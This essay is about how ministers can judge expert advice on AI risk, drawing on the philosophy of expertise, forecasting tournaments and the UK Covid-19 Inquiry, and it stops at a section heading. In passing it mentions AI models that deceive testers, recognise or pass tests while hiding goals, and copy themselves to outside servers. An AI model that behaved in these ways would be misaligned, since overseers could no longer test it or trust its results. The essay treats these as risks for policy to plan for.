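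Only other experts can check most of an expert's argument. Goldman suggests that a novice can still watch how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other often doesn't, the first probably knows the subject better. Fluency is a poorer sign, because people can get it from practice.

This test rarely separates the sides in the main dispute about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks disaster is almost certain, and Arvind Narayanan, who expects AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, have both spent years answering critics, and both will be able to keep replying in front of a minister. The test is more useful for narrow claims. Suppose AISI's testers describe how they got a model to explain a step in making a weapon, and the developer only repeats that the model is safe. The minister then has a reason to trust the testers on that point.

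Credentials are even less help. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Bengio and Hinton think AI could cause human extinction, while LeCun has repeatedly dismissed the idea. The award shows that all three know how to make neural networks learn, but no university offers a qualification in predicting whether humans will keep control of AI. Goldman treats a credential as a kind of agreement, since established authorities award it for mastering what they regard as a field's basic facts and methods, but the study of loss of control is too new to have many agreed facts.

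An expert's interests are often easier to find out. If only one of two experts has a reason to mislead, and a novice has nothing else to go on, Goldman thinks the novice should trust the other. But Guerrero's *Living with Ignorance* asks what to do when all the experts may be biased, which is close to the situation in AI. Developers' staff often own shares in their employers, many safety researchers depend on grants from donors who worry about AI, and well-known sceptics would lose face if they changed their minds. A minister can still discount claims that suit the person making them and give extra weight to claims that don't, such as a developer's report that its own model deceived its testers.

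Goldman also warns about biases that a whole field shares. Researchers who compete with other fields for money may habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence, and an outsider who asks a second researcher from the same field will hear the same exaggeration.

### Anderson's criteria

Elizabeth Anderson (2011) is more hopeful. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, she argues that anyone with an ordinary education and web access can work out whom to trust about global warming.

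Anderson first ranks people by expertise, from laypeople, through scientists in other fields, up to active researchers and the leaders whose findings they build on. She says people should then look for signs of dishonesty, such as a conflict of interest or a habit of misrepresenting opponents. They should also ask whether the expert behaves responsibly, by answering objections, sharing data and submitting work to peer review before taking it to the press. Finally, they should find out whether the trustworthy experts agree. If so, people should accept the consensus despite a few dissenters, and if not, suspend judgement.

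Anderson's criteria suit climate science, which has well-established journals and a clear consensus. With AI, it is hard to say which field the ranking should use. Machine-learning researchers would have the most citations, but the chance of a catastrophe also depends on how companies, armies and regulators behave, and specialists in those subjects would rank as outsiders on Anderson's scale.

A minister who applied Anderson's test of responsibility would mark down some of the best-informed people, including the government's own testers, for practices that may have nothing to do with dishonesty. Developers publish much of the best evidence on their own websites without peer review, and AISI keeps some of its findings private for security reasons. A minister can use a weaker version of the test and prefer claims that an outside team has checked. The test of honesty works better, because officials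 can look up whether a developer kept its earlier safety promises.

Anderson's advice to suspend judgement is reasonable for a citizen, but a minister can't follow it for long, because waiting while the experts argue means deciding to leave a model on sale.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) concludes that novices should give up trying to pick the right expert, because judging the experts themselves is too unreliable. That seems right about the probability of an AI catastrophe, but it is too pessimistic about narrower questions, where results show fairly soon which experts were right.

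### How much is agreement worth?

Goldman describes a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Agreement from a thousand followers adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion, even if the guru is usually right. A second expert's agreement is extra evidence only if that expert was more likely to agree when the claim was true than when it was false. An expert who ran a separate experiment meets this condition, as does one who checked the first expert's reasoning for mistakes and was willing to reject it.

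Experts are seldom as dependent as the guru's followers, or completely independent. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how much the cases in between are worth. Suppose *n* experts estimate the same quantity and are equally accurate. Each expert's error has variance *s*², a measure of its typical size, and the errors of any two experts have correlation *r*. If *r* is 0, one expert's error tells us nothing about another's, and if it is 1, they all make the same mistake. The average of their estimates then has an error variance of

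*s*² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

With *m* fully independent experts, the variance would be *s*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts that the group is worth:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Ten experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to about 1.6 independent experts (10/6.4). Adding more experts with the same correlation hardly helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

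| Correlation between errors | 3 experts | 10 experts | 100 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Correlations this high do occur. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* cites a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many advertising pages it would sell in a year. The average correlation between their forecasts was 0.60, and studies of economic models found correlations of 0.82 to 0.96. These figures may overstate the problem, because they are correlations between forecasts rather than between errors, and forecasters who are all correct will also agree.

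Nobody can measure *r*, the correlation between experts' errors, for forecasts of an AI catastrophe, because nobody knows the errors. Experts disagree widely about the danger, which suggests that *r* is not close to 1 across the whole field, but it is probably much higher within each camp. People who trained in the same few laboratories and read the same test results are likely to make the same mistakes, and colleagues at one developer also share its internal data and commercial interests. If twenty experts from one circle disagree with five from several unconnected ones, a minister shouldn't treat this as a four-to-one majority.

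By the same arithmetic, a minister would gain more from one expert with unrelated errors than from many more similar ones. Ninety more experts like the first ten would raise the group's worth from 1.56 to 1.66 independent experts. One equally accurate expert whose errors are unrelated to theirs would raise it to 2.56, provided the minister weighs that opinion separately instead of counting it as one vote in eleven. For AI, this could be an aviation accident investigator or a security specialist who has never worked with the other advisers. Either would probably know less about the models, so the real gain would be smaller.

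Even strong agreement among experts may be a poor guide to the quality of their judgement. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) examined expert panels that had answered questions with known answers and found that how closely the experts agreed did not predict how well the panel did.

### Who has forecast well?

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence a novice can get. Few people in 2001 could have calculated whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone there that day can check an astronomer's prediction. If someone keeps making correct predictions of this kind, a novice can infer that they have expertise without understanding their methods.

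The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a direct comparison between subject experts and superforecasters, who are generalists. By mid-2025, 38 of its shorter-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and that both did better than educated members of the public. Both groups greatly underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts.

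Later AI specialists have also made cautious forecasts about AI progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in 2026. That doesn't make the forecast wrong, but the experts can hardly have expected a proof so soon. Most of the panel's forecasts also implied much slower progress than the heads of AI companies predicted. On mathematics, at least, the people with the largest financial interest have so far looked closer to the truth, so a minister who ignored everyone with a conflict of interest would have been less prepared.

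AI systems have quickly become good forecasters. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested them on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The best models scored better than the site's ordinary users but clearly worse than its expert forecasters. Metaculus also runs contests between professional forecasters and bots. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the bots were 11 points behind on the contest's scale in the third quarter of 2024 and 20 points behind in the second quarter of 2025. But *FutureEval spring results* reports that in the spring 2026 contest, ten professionals answered 99 of the 297 questions and finished only slightly ahead of the best bots. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports a statistical tie.

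A separate test, ForecastBench, gave a similar result, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. If one leading system, from the company Cassi AI, were exactly as good as the superforecasters, there would still be about a 41% chance of seeing a gap as large as the one observed. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* says that excited claims about such results leave out important detail, though the company sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the matter.

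Officials can reasonably use AI forecasts for short-range questions, such as whether a rival government will pass an AI law this year. They should be more cautious about treating forecasts from several AI models as independent opinions, because developers train the models on much of the same text and the models' errors are probably correlated. When the question is how dangerous AI is, the company that built the model also has a stake in the answer.

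### Why a good record may not carry over

According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench takes its questions from prediction markets and from databases of things like armed conflict, economic statistics and share prices. Forecasters can look up how often similar events have happened, and they learn the answers fairly soon. An AI catastrophe has no such history. Expecting things to continue much as before works well on ordinary questions, but it could be badly wrong about an unprecedented event.

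Ministers can also learn very little about small probabilities from experience. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe in the next five years at 1% and another puts it at 0.1%. A minister who trusts them equally waits five years, and no catastrophe happens. The first expert gave this outcome a 99% chance and the second gave it 99.9%, so the minister should now favour the second by only 50.2 to 49.8, even though their estimates differed by a factor of ten. For human extinction, the record can only ever favour the optimists, because nobody would survive to observe the extinction.

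People who are good at short-range forecasts might also be better at long-range ones. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to use the tournament's 2030 questions to find out whether people who forecast accurately over five to eight years tend to hold particular views about long-term risk. Finding such a pattern would be useful, but it would not show that those views are correct.

### What ministers understood during the pandemic

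A minister needs some technical knowledge even to choose between experts, and Hallett found that many British ministers had too little. Helen MacNamara, the deputy cabinet secretary, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that many lacked confidence in their ability to understand technical material. Patrick Vallance wrote in his diary that Boris Johnson was "clearly bamboozled" after a meeting about schools in May 2020. In July Vallance wrote that Johnson had struggled with doubling times and "just couldn't get it". Johnson also found relative and absolute risk very hard to understand, though Vallance did not think Johnson's difficulties were unique.

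Exponential growth and relative risk both matter for AI. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it will grow from one hour to eight hours in a year. A minister who expects linear growth will plan for much less. Ministers can also misjudge a relative risk if they don't know the starting level. "This model doubles a novice's chance of making a biological weapon" could describe a rise from one in a million to two in a million, or from 10% to 20%, and only the second would justify an emergency order.

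Hallett proposed that the UK's governments prepare a short training module on basic scientific and modelling concepts, which ministers and officials, including those who handle communications, would take at the start of an emergency. The training would cost little and is worth doing, but it probably wouldn't be enough. SAGE's modellers had already written explanatory notes and given briefings, and ministers still misunderstood them. An AI emergency may also have no obvious first day, so ministers responsible for AI should have the training when they take office, and practise on a real test report.

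### Staff who can question the advice

Training can't turn a minister into a specialist, so governments also need officials who can question specialists. Vallance told the Inquiry that the centre of government should have people who know enough about science and data to understand the evidence and its implications. The UK moved towards this during the pandemic, when two modellers joined the Cabinet Office's Covid-19 Taskforce part-time. From December 2020 the Taskforce's head attended SAGE meetings, which gave the scientists a better idea of which policies were possible.

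Sasse, Haddon and Nice (2020), in *Science advice in a crisis*, report that the UK Treasury designed Eat Out to Help Out, which subsidised restaurant meals in August 2020, without consulting the government's leading epidemiologists. Later studies associated the scheme with more infections. The paper recommends giving each department's chief scientific adviser more influence and resources, and having ministers get to know their advisers through inductions and planning exercises.

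Relying on one or two people is also risky. Ian Young, chief scientific adviser to Northern Ireland's health department, was on sick leave from 12 February to 23 March 2020. Northern Ireland had no scientific advisory group of its own until he set one up on 27 April. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that very few people there, if any, could have challenged the official advice in an informed way. Most governments similarly have few people who could challenge the advice they get on AI.

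Britain has more specialists than most countries, but they mainly work at AISI, which produces much of the advice. The prime minister's office and the Treasury need a few people of their own who can read an AISI report and ask how many times the testers tried, whether the developer had removed the safeguards, and whether the model could have recognised the test. These people could come on loan from universities, or from AISI if they don't review their own work.

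SAGE's members did not deal with ministers directly, so ministers rarely questioned the advice except through Vallance and Chris Whitty. To get around this, Johnson looked outside government for people to challenge the advice, including at a meeting on 20 September 2020. Carl Heneghan, one of the dissenting scientists there, had been attending Cabinet Office discussions since April, and he kept talking to Johnson and his advisers until 1 November.

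Johnson was right to want to hear objections, but the meeting left him to judge between epidemiologists on the course of an exponential epidemic. Two months earlier, Vallance had despaired of explaining doubling times to him. Johnson could have got more from the meeting by asking everyone, including SAGE's modellers, to write down how many Covid patients would be in hospital in four weeks under the existing rules. One round of forecasts is a small sample, but it would have been a better guide to whose judgement to trust than how confident each expert sounded. He would have had the results by mid-October, about two weeks before he decided on a second lockdown.

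Before a new AI model is released, ministers could ask both worried and sceptical advisers how long AISI will need to break the model's safeguards, or whether criminals will use the model in a serious cyberattack within six months. They could record the answers and later check them against what happened.

### Deference or independent judgement?

The legal scholar Edward Cheng makes a strong case for deference. In *The Consensus Rule* (2022), he argues that American courts ask judges and jurors to decide scientific questions they are not competent to decide. Evans, a social scientist at Cardiff University, explains that under the alternative, a court would ask whether the relevant experts believe a chemical causes a disease, rather than whether it does.

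Political leaders who trust their own reading of the science can do enormous harm. Around 2000, South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, took seriously a small group of dissidents who denied that HIV causes AIDS, and his government held back antiretroviral drugs. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard estimated in 2008 that the delay caused more than 330,000 deaths. Like Johnson, Mbeki had sought out challenges to the official view, but the consensus he overruled rested on many independent studies.

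The philosopher Moti Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts who judge under uncertainty have much the same biases as novices and are not significantly more likely to be right. The experts in the 2022 tournament forecast better than the public, which is evidence against such a general claim. But deference can also make ministers passive. Sasse and colleagues found that in early 2020 ministers sometimes waited until the scientific evidence was overwhelming instead of making their own judgement, and that this appears to have been a big factor in the late lockdown.

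How far ministers should defer to experts depends on the question. If two teams test a model separately and both find that it can break into a power company's network, a minister has no good reason to doubt them. Forecasts of what models will be able to do next year also deserve considerable trust, though ministers should allow for experts' tendency to underestimate progress. No one has earned deference on the chance that people will lose control of AI by 2100, so ministers should take the whole range of informed estimates seriously and choose a policy that would be tolerable whether the lowest or the highest proved right.

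Ministers will sometimes overrule experts with a good record, and they are entitled to, because the decision is theirs. When they do, they should write down which finding they doubt, why, and what result would change their minds. They should also ask an official to check for that result every few months.

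## Where does advice end and the political decision begin?

A minister who follows expert advice should have to defend the decision in public, just as one who overrules it does. Scientists can estimate how many infections a school closure would prevent, but they have no special authority to say whether that is worth a term of lost lessons. Voters elect politicians to make such choices. British officials sum this up as "advisers advise and ministers decide", a slogan that Birch (2021), in *Science and policy in extremis*, traces to Margaret Thatcher.

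In 2020, ministers and scientists both blurred the division between advice and political decisions. Ministers described their own choices as science, while scientists sometimes recommended policies and sometimes neglected ones they expected ministers to reject.

### "Following the science"

A version of the phrase "following the science" came up at 15 of the 30 press conferences the UK government held between 17 March and 17 April 2020. Hallett found that the phrase obscured ministers' accountability by implying that scientists had dictated their decisions, when ministers were also weighing economic, social and practical concerns. It also suggested that scientists had one settled view, although SAGE's advice combined a range of opinions and changed with the evidence.

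Suppose a minister closes schools and says that protecting hospitals matters more than a term of lessons. Voters can see that judgement and disagree with it. If the minister says only that the science required the closure, voters can't tell how the minister weighed the two harms, or whether anyone did. Birch calls this an "accountability gap". Voters can't vote the scientists out, and the ministers can say that they trusted their advisers.

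Some politicians and officials defended the phrase. Robin Swann, Northern Ireland's health minister, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that scientists had advised and politicians had then decided. That is true, but the phrase hid this division from the public. Patrick Vallance said it "elided the advice with the policy". Boris Johnson said he had seen its limits after talking to Chris Whitty on 28 February 2020, because many of the choices were moral and political, but his government went on using it for weeks.

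Hallett prefers "informed by the science", though she accepts that this phrase still leaves out the other considerations. Ministers can name those considerations, as they did over social distancing. In June 2020 SAGE advised that standing one metre apart carried two to ten times the risk of standing two metres apart. Johnson shortened the recommended distance, and the government published a review that weighed the extra risk against the "severe economic costs" of keeping people two metres apart. Anyone could see what the scientists had said and why ministers had shortened the distance despite the risk. The Government Office for Science cited the case to the Inquiry as an example of keeping advice separate from the decision.

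The AI equivalent of "following the science" would be "the tests show that this model is safe", which hides the minister's own judgement of how much risk is acceptable. The minister could instead say that the safeguards are weak, that hospitals need the model so the government is not asking for a delay, and what finding would change that decision.

### Light and heavy advice

Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, distinguishes "normatively light" advice, which describes the probable effects of each option without endorsing any, from "normatively heavy" advice, which recommends one to the minister. Light advice still involves some value judgements, such as which options to include, but it leaves the biggest ones to politicians.

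Neil Ferguson told MPs in March 2020 that "SAGE does not recommend policy". Birch compared this claim with SAGE's papers and found that it was mostly true until the end of February.

| Date in 2020 | What SAGE or its modelling subgroup wrote | Type of advice |
|---|---|---|
| 26 February | Whether to begin with strict or mild measures is "a political decision" | Light |
| 5 March | "The science supports" isolating cases and their households | Borderline |
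| 9 March | "Implementing a subset of measures would be ideal" | Heavy |
| 16 March | Wide social distancing and school closures "should be followed as soon as practical" | Heavy |
| 18 March | The evidence "now supports" closing schools nationally | Heavy in effect |

On 9 March SAGE in effect advised against the strictest package, because it feared a worse wave in the autumn. A week later Ferguson's team concluded that suppressing the virus was the "only viable strategy". In their model, schools would be closed about two-thirds of the time for at least 18 months, unless a vaccine came sooner. To call suppression the only viable strategy, they had to judge that overwhelmed hospitals would be worse than the lost schooling. That judgment was not an epidemiological finding, though most people might have agreed with it.

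Birch thinks advisers should normally keep to light advice, so that voters can hold somebody to account. He makes an exception for emergencies that meet three conditions: the advisers have good reason to believe that one action is the best available way to avert a terrible outcome, a neutral list of options would not reliably lead ministers to take it, and the outcome is bad enough to outweigh the loss of accountability. Birch thinks the advice of 16 March met all three, but that the advice of early March failed the first because it rested on assumptions SAGE had not justified, including that no vaccine or effective contact tracing would arrive in time.

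But the advisers themselves judge whether the conditions hold, and SAGE's participants presumably felt justified on 5 March too. The best safeguard Birch proposes is that anyone who gives heavy advice should also describe when ministers would regret taking it. In early March SAGE would have had to write that its plan could lead to tens of thousands of avoidable deaths if a vaccine came early. A minister who read that would probably have asked how likely an early vaccine was.

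Birch also thinks SAGE should have been blunter in September 2020. SAGE gave ministers a shortlist of five measures, and they adopted one, advice to work from home, along with some weaker measures of their own. If SAGE had plainly recommended adopting all five, ministers would have found it harder to claim they were following its advice. But blunt advice doesn't always work. On 9 October Vallance and Whitty warned the cabinet secretary that the minimum restrictions in the top level of a planned three-tier system would not stop infections growing where they were rising fast. Vallance wrote that he expected "increasing numbers of cases". Ministers still introduced the system five days later.

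That warning was still a good model for advisers. It stated the consequence without softening it, and Vallance added that ministers should have "seen and understood the implications of the choice".

Advice to halt AI development worldwide does not yet meet Birch's first condition, because informed estimates of the danger range from almost nothing to near certainty. A narrower finding could meet it. If AISI found the night before a release that a model could reliably guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, its staff should feel free to tell the prime minister to seek a delay.

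### How much evidence is enough?

Even an adviser who recommends nothing has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to report something as a finding. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that this decision depends on values. No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one always runs some risk of being wrong, which philosophers now call inductive risk. The worse the mistake would be, the more evidence the scientist should want. Rudner's example was that we should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

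Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report a probability and let other people decide what to do with it. Scientists can't know every use of a result anyway. For example, a batch of polio vaccine might be pure enough for animals but not for children. This view is attractive as a model for government advice because advisers can supply the probability and leave the value judgments to the minister.

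Reporting a probability doesn't remove the problem completely. Rudner had already pointed out that "the probability is 5%" is itself a claim that a scientist has to accept on limited evidence. Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) shows that similar choices arise long before anyone calculates a probability. In studies of whether the chemical dioxin causes cancer, pathologists looked at the same slides of rat liver and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting the doubtful slides as tumours raises the risk of needless regulation but lowers the risk of preventable cancers.

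AI testers can end up making a political decision when they choose how to count results. Suppose they ask a model 100 times for help with a dangerous step in chemistry, and it gives 20 usable answers, 15 doubtful ones and 65 useless ones. Suppose also that ministers have said a success rate above 30% would alarm them. The rate is 35% if the testers count the doubtful answers as successes and 20% if they don't, so their choice determines whether the result passes the ministers' threshold. The testers can leave the decision to ministers by reporting both figures and describing the doubtful answers.

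In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas argues that values can help settle how much evidence to require but must never take the place of evidence. By this standard, a tester may require little evidence before reporting a possible weapons risk, but may not invent a risk out of dislike for a company.

### A 5% risk and two opposite decisions

Simple arithmetic shows why a probability alone can't settle a policy. Let *L* be the loss if a disaster happens, *p* its probability, *C* the cost of a protective measure, and *e* the share of the expected loss that the measure would remove. The expected loss is *pL*, so the measure saves *epL* on average. It is worth taking when *epL* is greater than *C*, which means when

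*p* > *C* / (*eL*).

Suppose the measure costs 1 unit and would halve the expected loss. An adviser puts the probability of the disaster at 5%.

| Loss if the disaster happens | Probability needed to justify the measure | Expected saving at 5% | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 2.5 | Act |
| 10 | 20% | 0.25 | Don't act |

Two ministers can accept the same 5% risk estimate and reach opposite decisions without either making a mistake. An adviser who reports that the risk is "too low to justify action" has therefore chosen a value for *L*, perhaps without noticing. Advisers can supply *p* and much of the evidence about *e*. They can also estimate deaths and lost income, but how much weight to give each is a political question.

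The formula assumes that somebody knows *p*, but Birch notes that SAGE's scientists could not assign precise probabilities to their scenarios. The problem is worse for AI. If experts' estimates run from 0.1% to 50%, a threshold of 2% falls inside the range and the formula gives no clear answer. The disagreement matters less for cheap measures. If *e* is 0.5 and *L* is 100, a measure that costs 0.01 units is justified at any probability above 0.02%, which is below even the lowest estimate.

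A minister who waits may get better evidence, but the measure may become less effective in the meantime. Restricting the developer of a dangerous model achieves much less once anyone can download the model. If the measure's effectiveness, *e*, falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the threshold for the larger loss rises from 2% to 10%.

The formula also adds up all the costs, even though a few companies might pay for the measure while everyone else gets the protection. And if *L* includes human extinction, some people would set it so high that the threshold drops almost to zero and nearly any precaution passes. Ministers should then look harder at *C*, which has to include the harm a drastic measure could do, such as giving a government emergency powers that it never gives up.

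### Asking a question that advisers can answer

Scientists can end up making political decisions because ministers have not said what they want. John Edmunds told the Inquiry that SAGE's modellers were slow to study lockdown because it was not clear to him that "such radical measures were politically acceptable". Consistent with this, Birch found no firm evidence in the papers he examined that SAGE had treated long-term school closures as a realistic possibility before 16 March.

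The modellers had guessed what politicians would tolerate, and ministers could not correct the guess because they did not know about it. Hallett attributes such caution to a lack of clearly stated objectives and "red lines". Ministers should tell their advisers which options they have ruled out, but should also commission work on at least one of those. British ministers went from mild measures to a national lockdown in less than two weeks, so a red line is a poor guide to what a government will do in an emergency.

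An objective has to be specific enough to guide advisers' work. Robert Hoyle, a scientist in the Welsh Government, asked at his first advisory meeting what the strategy was, and gathered that it was essentially to reduce harm. "Safe and innovative AI" would be just as unhelpful, because advisers couldn't tell from it how long a delay ministers would accept for a given gain in safety.

Requests for advice also need screening. Vallance said that the government often asked questions "too granular for the evidence that was available", and that requests to model very specific policies overwhelmed the modellers. Other scientists complained that questions were too vague. Departments often went straight to SAGE's subgroups. Catherine Noakes, who chaired the subgroup on how the virus spread indoors, recalled "almost impossible timescales". Whitty thought there should have been a central clearing house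 from the start, where senior scientists and policymakers decided together which requests came first. Officials set up something similar in summer 2020. A few departments with urgent questions could overwhelm AISI in the same way.

| Vague question | What advisers would have to guess | Better question |
|---|---|---|
| Is this model safe? | Safe for whom, and compared with what | How much more often do novices complete these five laboratory steps with the model than with a search engine? |
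| Should we license developers? | What ministers want licences to achieve | Which of these three schemes would have caught last year's serious incidents, and what would each cost? |
| Could AI escape human control? | Whether ministers want a probability or a plan | If a developer reported tonight that a model had copied itself to outside servers, what could we do by morning? |

SAGE's work on the route out of lockdown in early 2021 shows how a clear request from ministers can help scientists give useful advice. According to the Government Office for Science, the scientists knew what ministers wanted to achieve and had much better data on hospital admissions and deaths than before. They could therefore advise leaving about five weeks between steps, long enough to see how each one had affected infections. The office ran SAGE's secretariat, so it has an interest in presenting this work as a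 success, but SAGE had indeed lacked clear aims and good data a year earlier.

Advisers should also be able to raise subjects that nobody has asked about, because a minister who doesn't know that a new kind of AI risk exists can't commission a paper on it. Scotland's Covid-19 advisory group raised subjects unprompted eight times, on topics from testing to risk communication.

### Forecasts and "what if" scenarios

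Ministers often mistook scenarios for forecasts during the pandemic, so they should say which one they want when they commission advice. A minister who wants a forecast might ask how many Covid cases there will be next week, while one who wants a scenario might ask how many patients would need intensive care if the government closed restaurants.

The UK's "reasonable worst-case scenarios" were especially confusing. Hallett defines one as the worst that could realistically happen if nobody took countermeasures. But the version drawn up in summer 2020 assumed that the government would act in mid-September and stop infections from rising. The modelling subgroup wrote that it had agreed this with ministers. Events were worse in this respect than the official worst case, because the government failed to take effective measures and infections kept growing until it announced a second lockdown at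 the end of October.

Birch sensibly concludes that ministers can tell modellers which measures they are willing to take, because that is a political fact, but should not tell them how well the measures will work.

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written with AISI and the science department, avoids that mistake. Its five scenarios assume no policy intervention by the UK government, so officials can test their own plans against them. In "Slow Burn", progress slows and AI disrupts less than people expected. In "Open Frontier", progress also slows, but models that anyone can download nearly match the best private ones, and criminals use them widely. In "Augmented Growth", AI does most of what a remote worker can do by 2030, but most people keep their jobs. In "Transformation Economy", AI also does most of this work by 2030, and many people lose their jobs. In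 "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at almost every mental task, and systems with concealed goals control critical infrastructure.

Officials could use these scenarios to test Britain's current arrangement, in which a few developers voluntarily let AISI examine their models. The arrangement would probably work in Augmented Growth, where the leading developers are a handful of American companies and allied countries share safety standards. In Open Frontier, it would miss many developers, and users could remove a model's safeguards after the test. In Take-Off, the United States controls access to the best systems and might not share them, and a system that hides its goals might pass the test. Officials can work on these weaknesses now, without knowing which scenario will occur.

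The office says the scenarios are "not predictions" and declines to estimate their likelihood. This makes them harder to misuse, but a minister can't work out from them how much to spend on preparing for each one. The office also doesn't keep strictly to its own rule, because its key findings include forecasts, such as that a few companies will probably still dominate the most advanced AI in 2030. That implies that Open Frontier, in which many companies and countries compete, is one of the less likely scenarios. The forecasts would be clearer if the office printed them separately and attached probabilities to them.

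### Thresholds agreed in advance

The office also suggests that departments work out what to measure to know which future they are heading for, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). A government then needs to decide how it will respond to the results.

Britain has not publicly done this for loss of control. In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked what mechanisms the government used to coordinate its preparations for it. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) replied by describing AISI's research and a fund of up to £27 million for work on keeping AI systems to their intended goals. He added that the government would legislate "on the basis of evidence where any serious gaps exist", but did not say how much evidence would be enough, the question Rudner raised. The government may have private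 plans, but outsiders can't tell from this answer what would make it act.

Ministers could settle the question beforehand. They might decide, for example, that if two separate teams find that a model raises novices' success at a key step in making a biological weapon from 5% to more than 25%, the government will ask the developer to hold back the release and will call an emergency meeting within a day. Ministers would then have made the value judgement before knowing whose model it was or how much money depended on it. The testers would only have to report whether the model had crossed the threshold. Their advice would be light in Birch's sense and still lead to quick action.

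The threshold should be something testers can measure, since nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe. It would still need regular revision, because models change quickly and some can recognise a test. Ministers might be tempted to move the threshold as soon as an important company crossed it. They should be free to move it, because a rule written a year earlier may be wrong, but they should have to explain the change to Parliament.

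### How close should advisers be to ministers?

Advisers need enough access to be heard and enough independence to give unwelcome news. *Institutional boundaries and the challenges of aligning science advice and policy dynamics* (Tuohy, Bevan and Brown, 2023) describes this as a tension between two kinds of accountability. Scientists answer to other scientists, who check their work, while governments answer to voters. SAGE was close to the Cabinet's emergency machinery, which gave it a secretariat and let it start work before the UK had detected its first case. But the government controlled when SAGE's advice came out, and scientists and officials came to share a belief that the epidemic was unstoppable, which became hard to challenge.

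The same trade-off arises with CAISSI, the American testing centre. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

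Critics quoted by ABC News fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. A White House official gave The Information a practical reason, poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

Both readings are plausible. A small centre with no permanent director could benefit from a powerful patron, and no one has shown that the White House changed a finding. But much of the evidence comes from anonymous sources, and CAISI no longer publishes its test reports, so outsiders could not detect a change. An informal reporting line is worse than a formal one because it leaves no clear record of who saw a result and what they asked for. Kratsios also co-chairs PCAST, the council that is writing the president's report on AI risk. If he also oversees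 the testers, the president may hear two apparently separate sources of advice through one person.

Britain is also moving its testers closer to the centre of government. In July 2026 it announced that responsibility for AISI would pass to a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. Closeness by itself is therefore weak evidence of political interference. It matters more whether the testers can publish and whether the people they report to are also responsible for promoting AI.

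Hallett considered a similar question about Northern Ireland. Michael McBride, the chief medical officer, advised the whole government on Covid-19, but he was also one of the health department's senior managers. He was responsible for public health policy, oversaw the Public Health Agency on the department's behalf and helped to run the response. He told the Inquiry that doing both jobs was like "trying to wear two hats", though he maintained that his professional advice was independent. Hallett found it difficult to see how McBride could advise other ministers without the department's interests affecting what he said. She recommended making the post purely advisory, with no managerial responsibilities in the department.

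The old arrangement can be defended because small governments have few experts, and someone who runs a service knows what it can do. But a manager who advises on a programme is partly judging their own work. Although Hallett's recommendation covers a single post, the reasoning applies equally to an official who has to spread AI through public services and also advise on whether a model is too dangerous to use.

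Vallance's career since the pandemic raises this problem in Britain. He was Government Chief Scientific Adviser until 2023 and later became science minister. In July 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, appointed him chair of a new AI Taskforce. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* gives the Taskforce the job of directing AI strategy, with an emphasis on economic growth and getting public services to use AI. Vallance reports directly to Burnham, and the Taskforce is in the same office that is taking over AISI.

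Vallance gives Burnham a chair who can read a technical paper and knows from experience how ministers misread them. He changed roles openly, and nothing suggests that he has hidden a risk. But he now has a programme to deliver, and a warning that delayed it would count against his own results. Ministers and the public may still see him as the independent scientist he was in 2020.

Burnham should therefore get advice on dangerous models from people who are not responsible for how quickly the country adopts AI. Angela McLean, Vallance's successor as chief scientific adviser, could give it, and so could AISI's directors, who wrote to Burnham directly in November. She and the directors should have a written right to see the prime minister without going through the Taskforce.

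## How much of the advice should be published?

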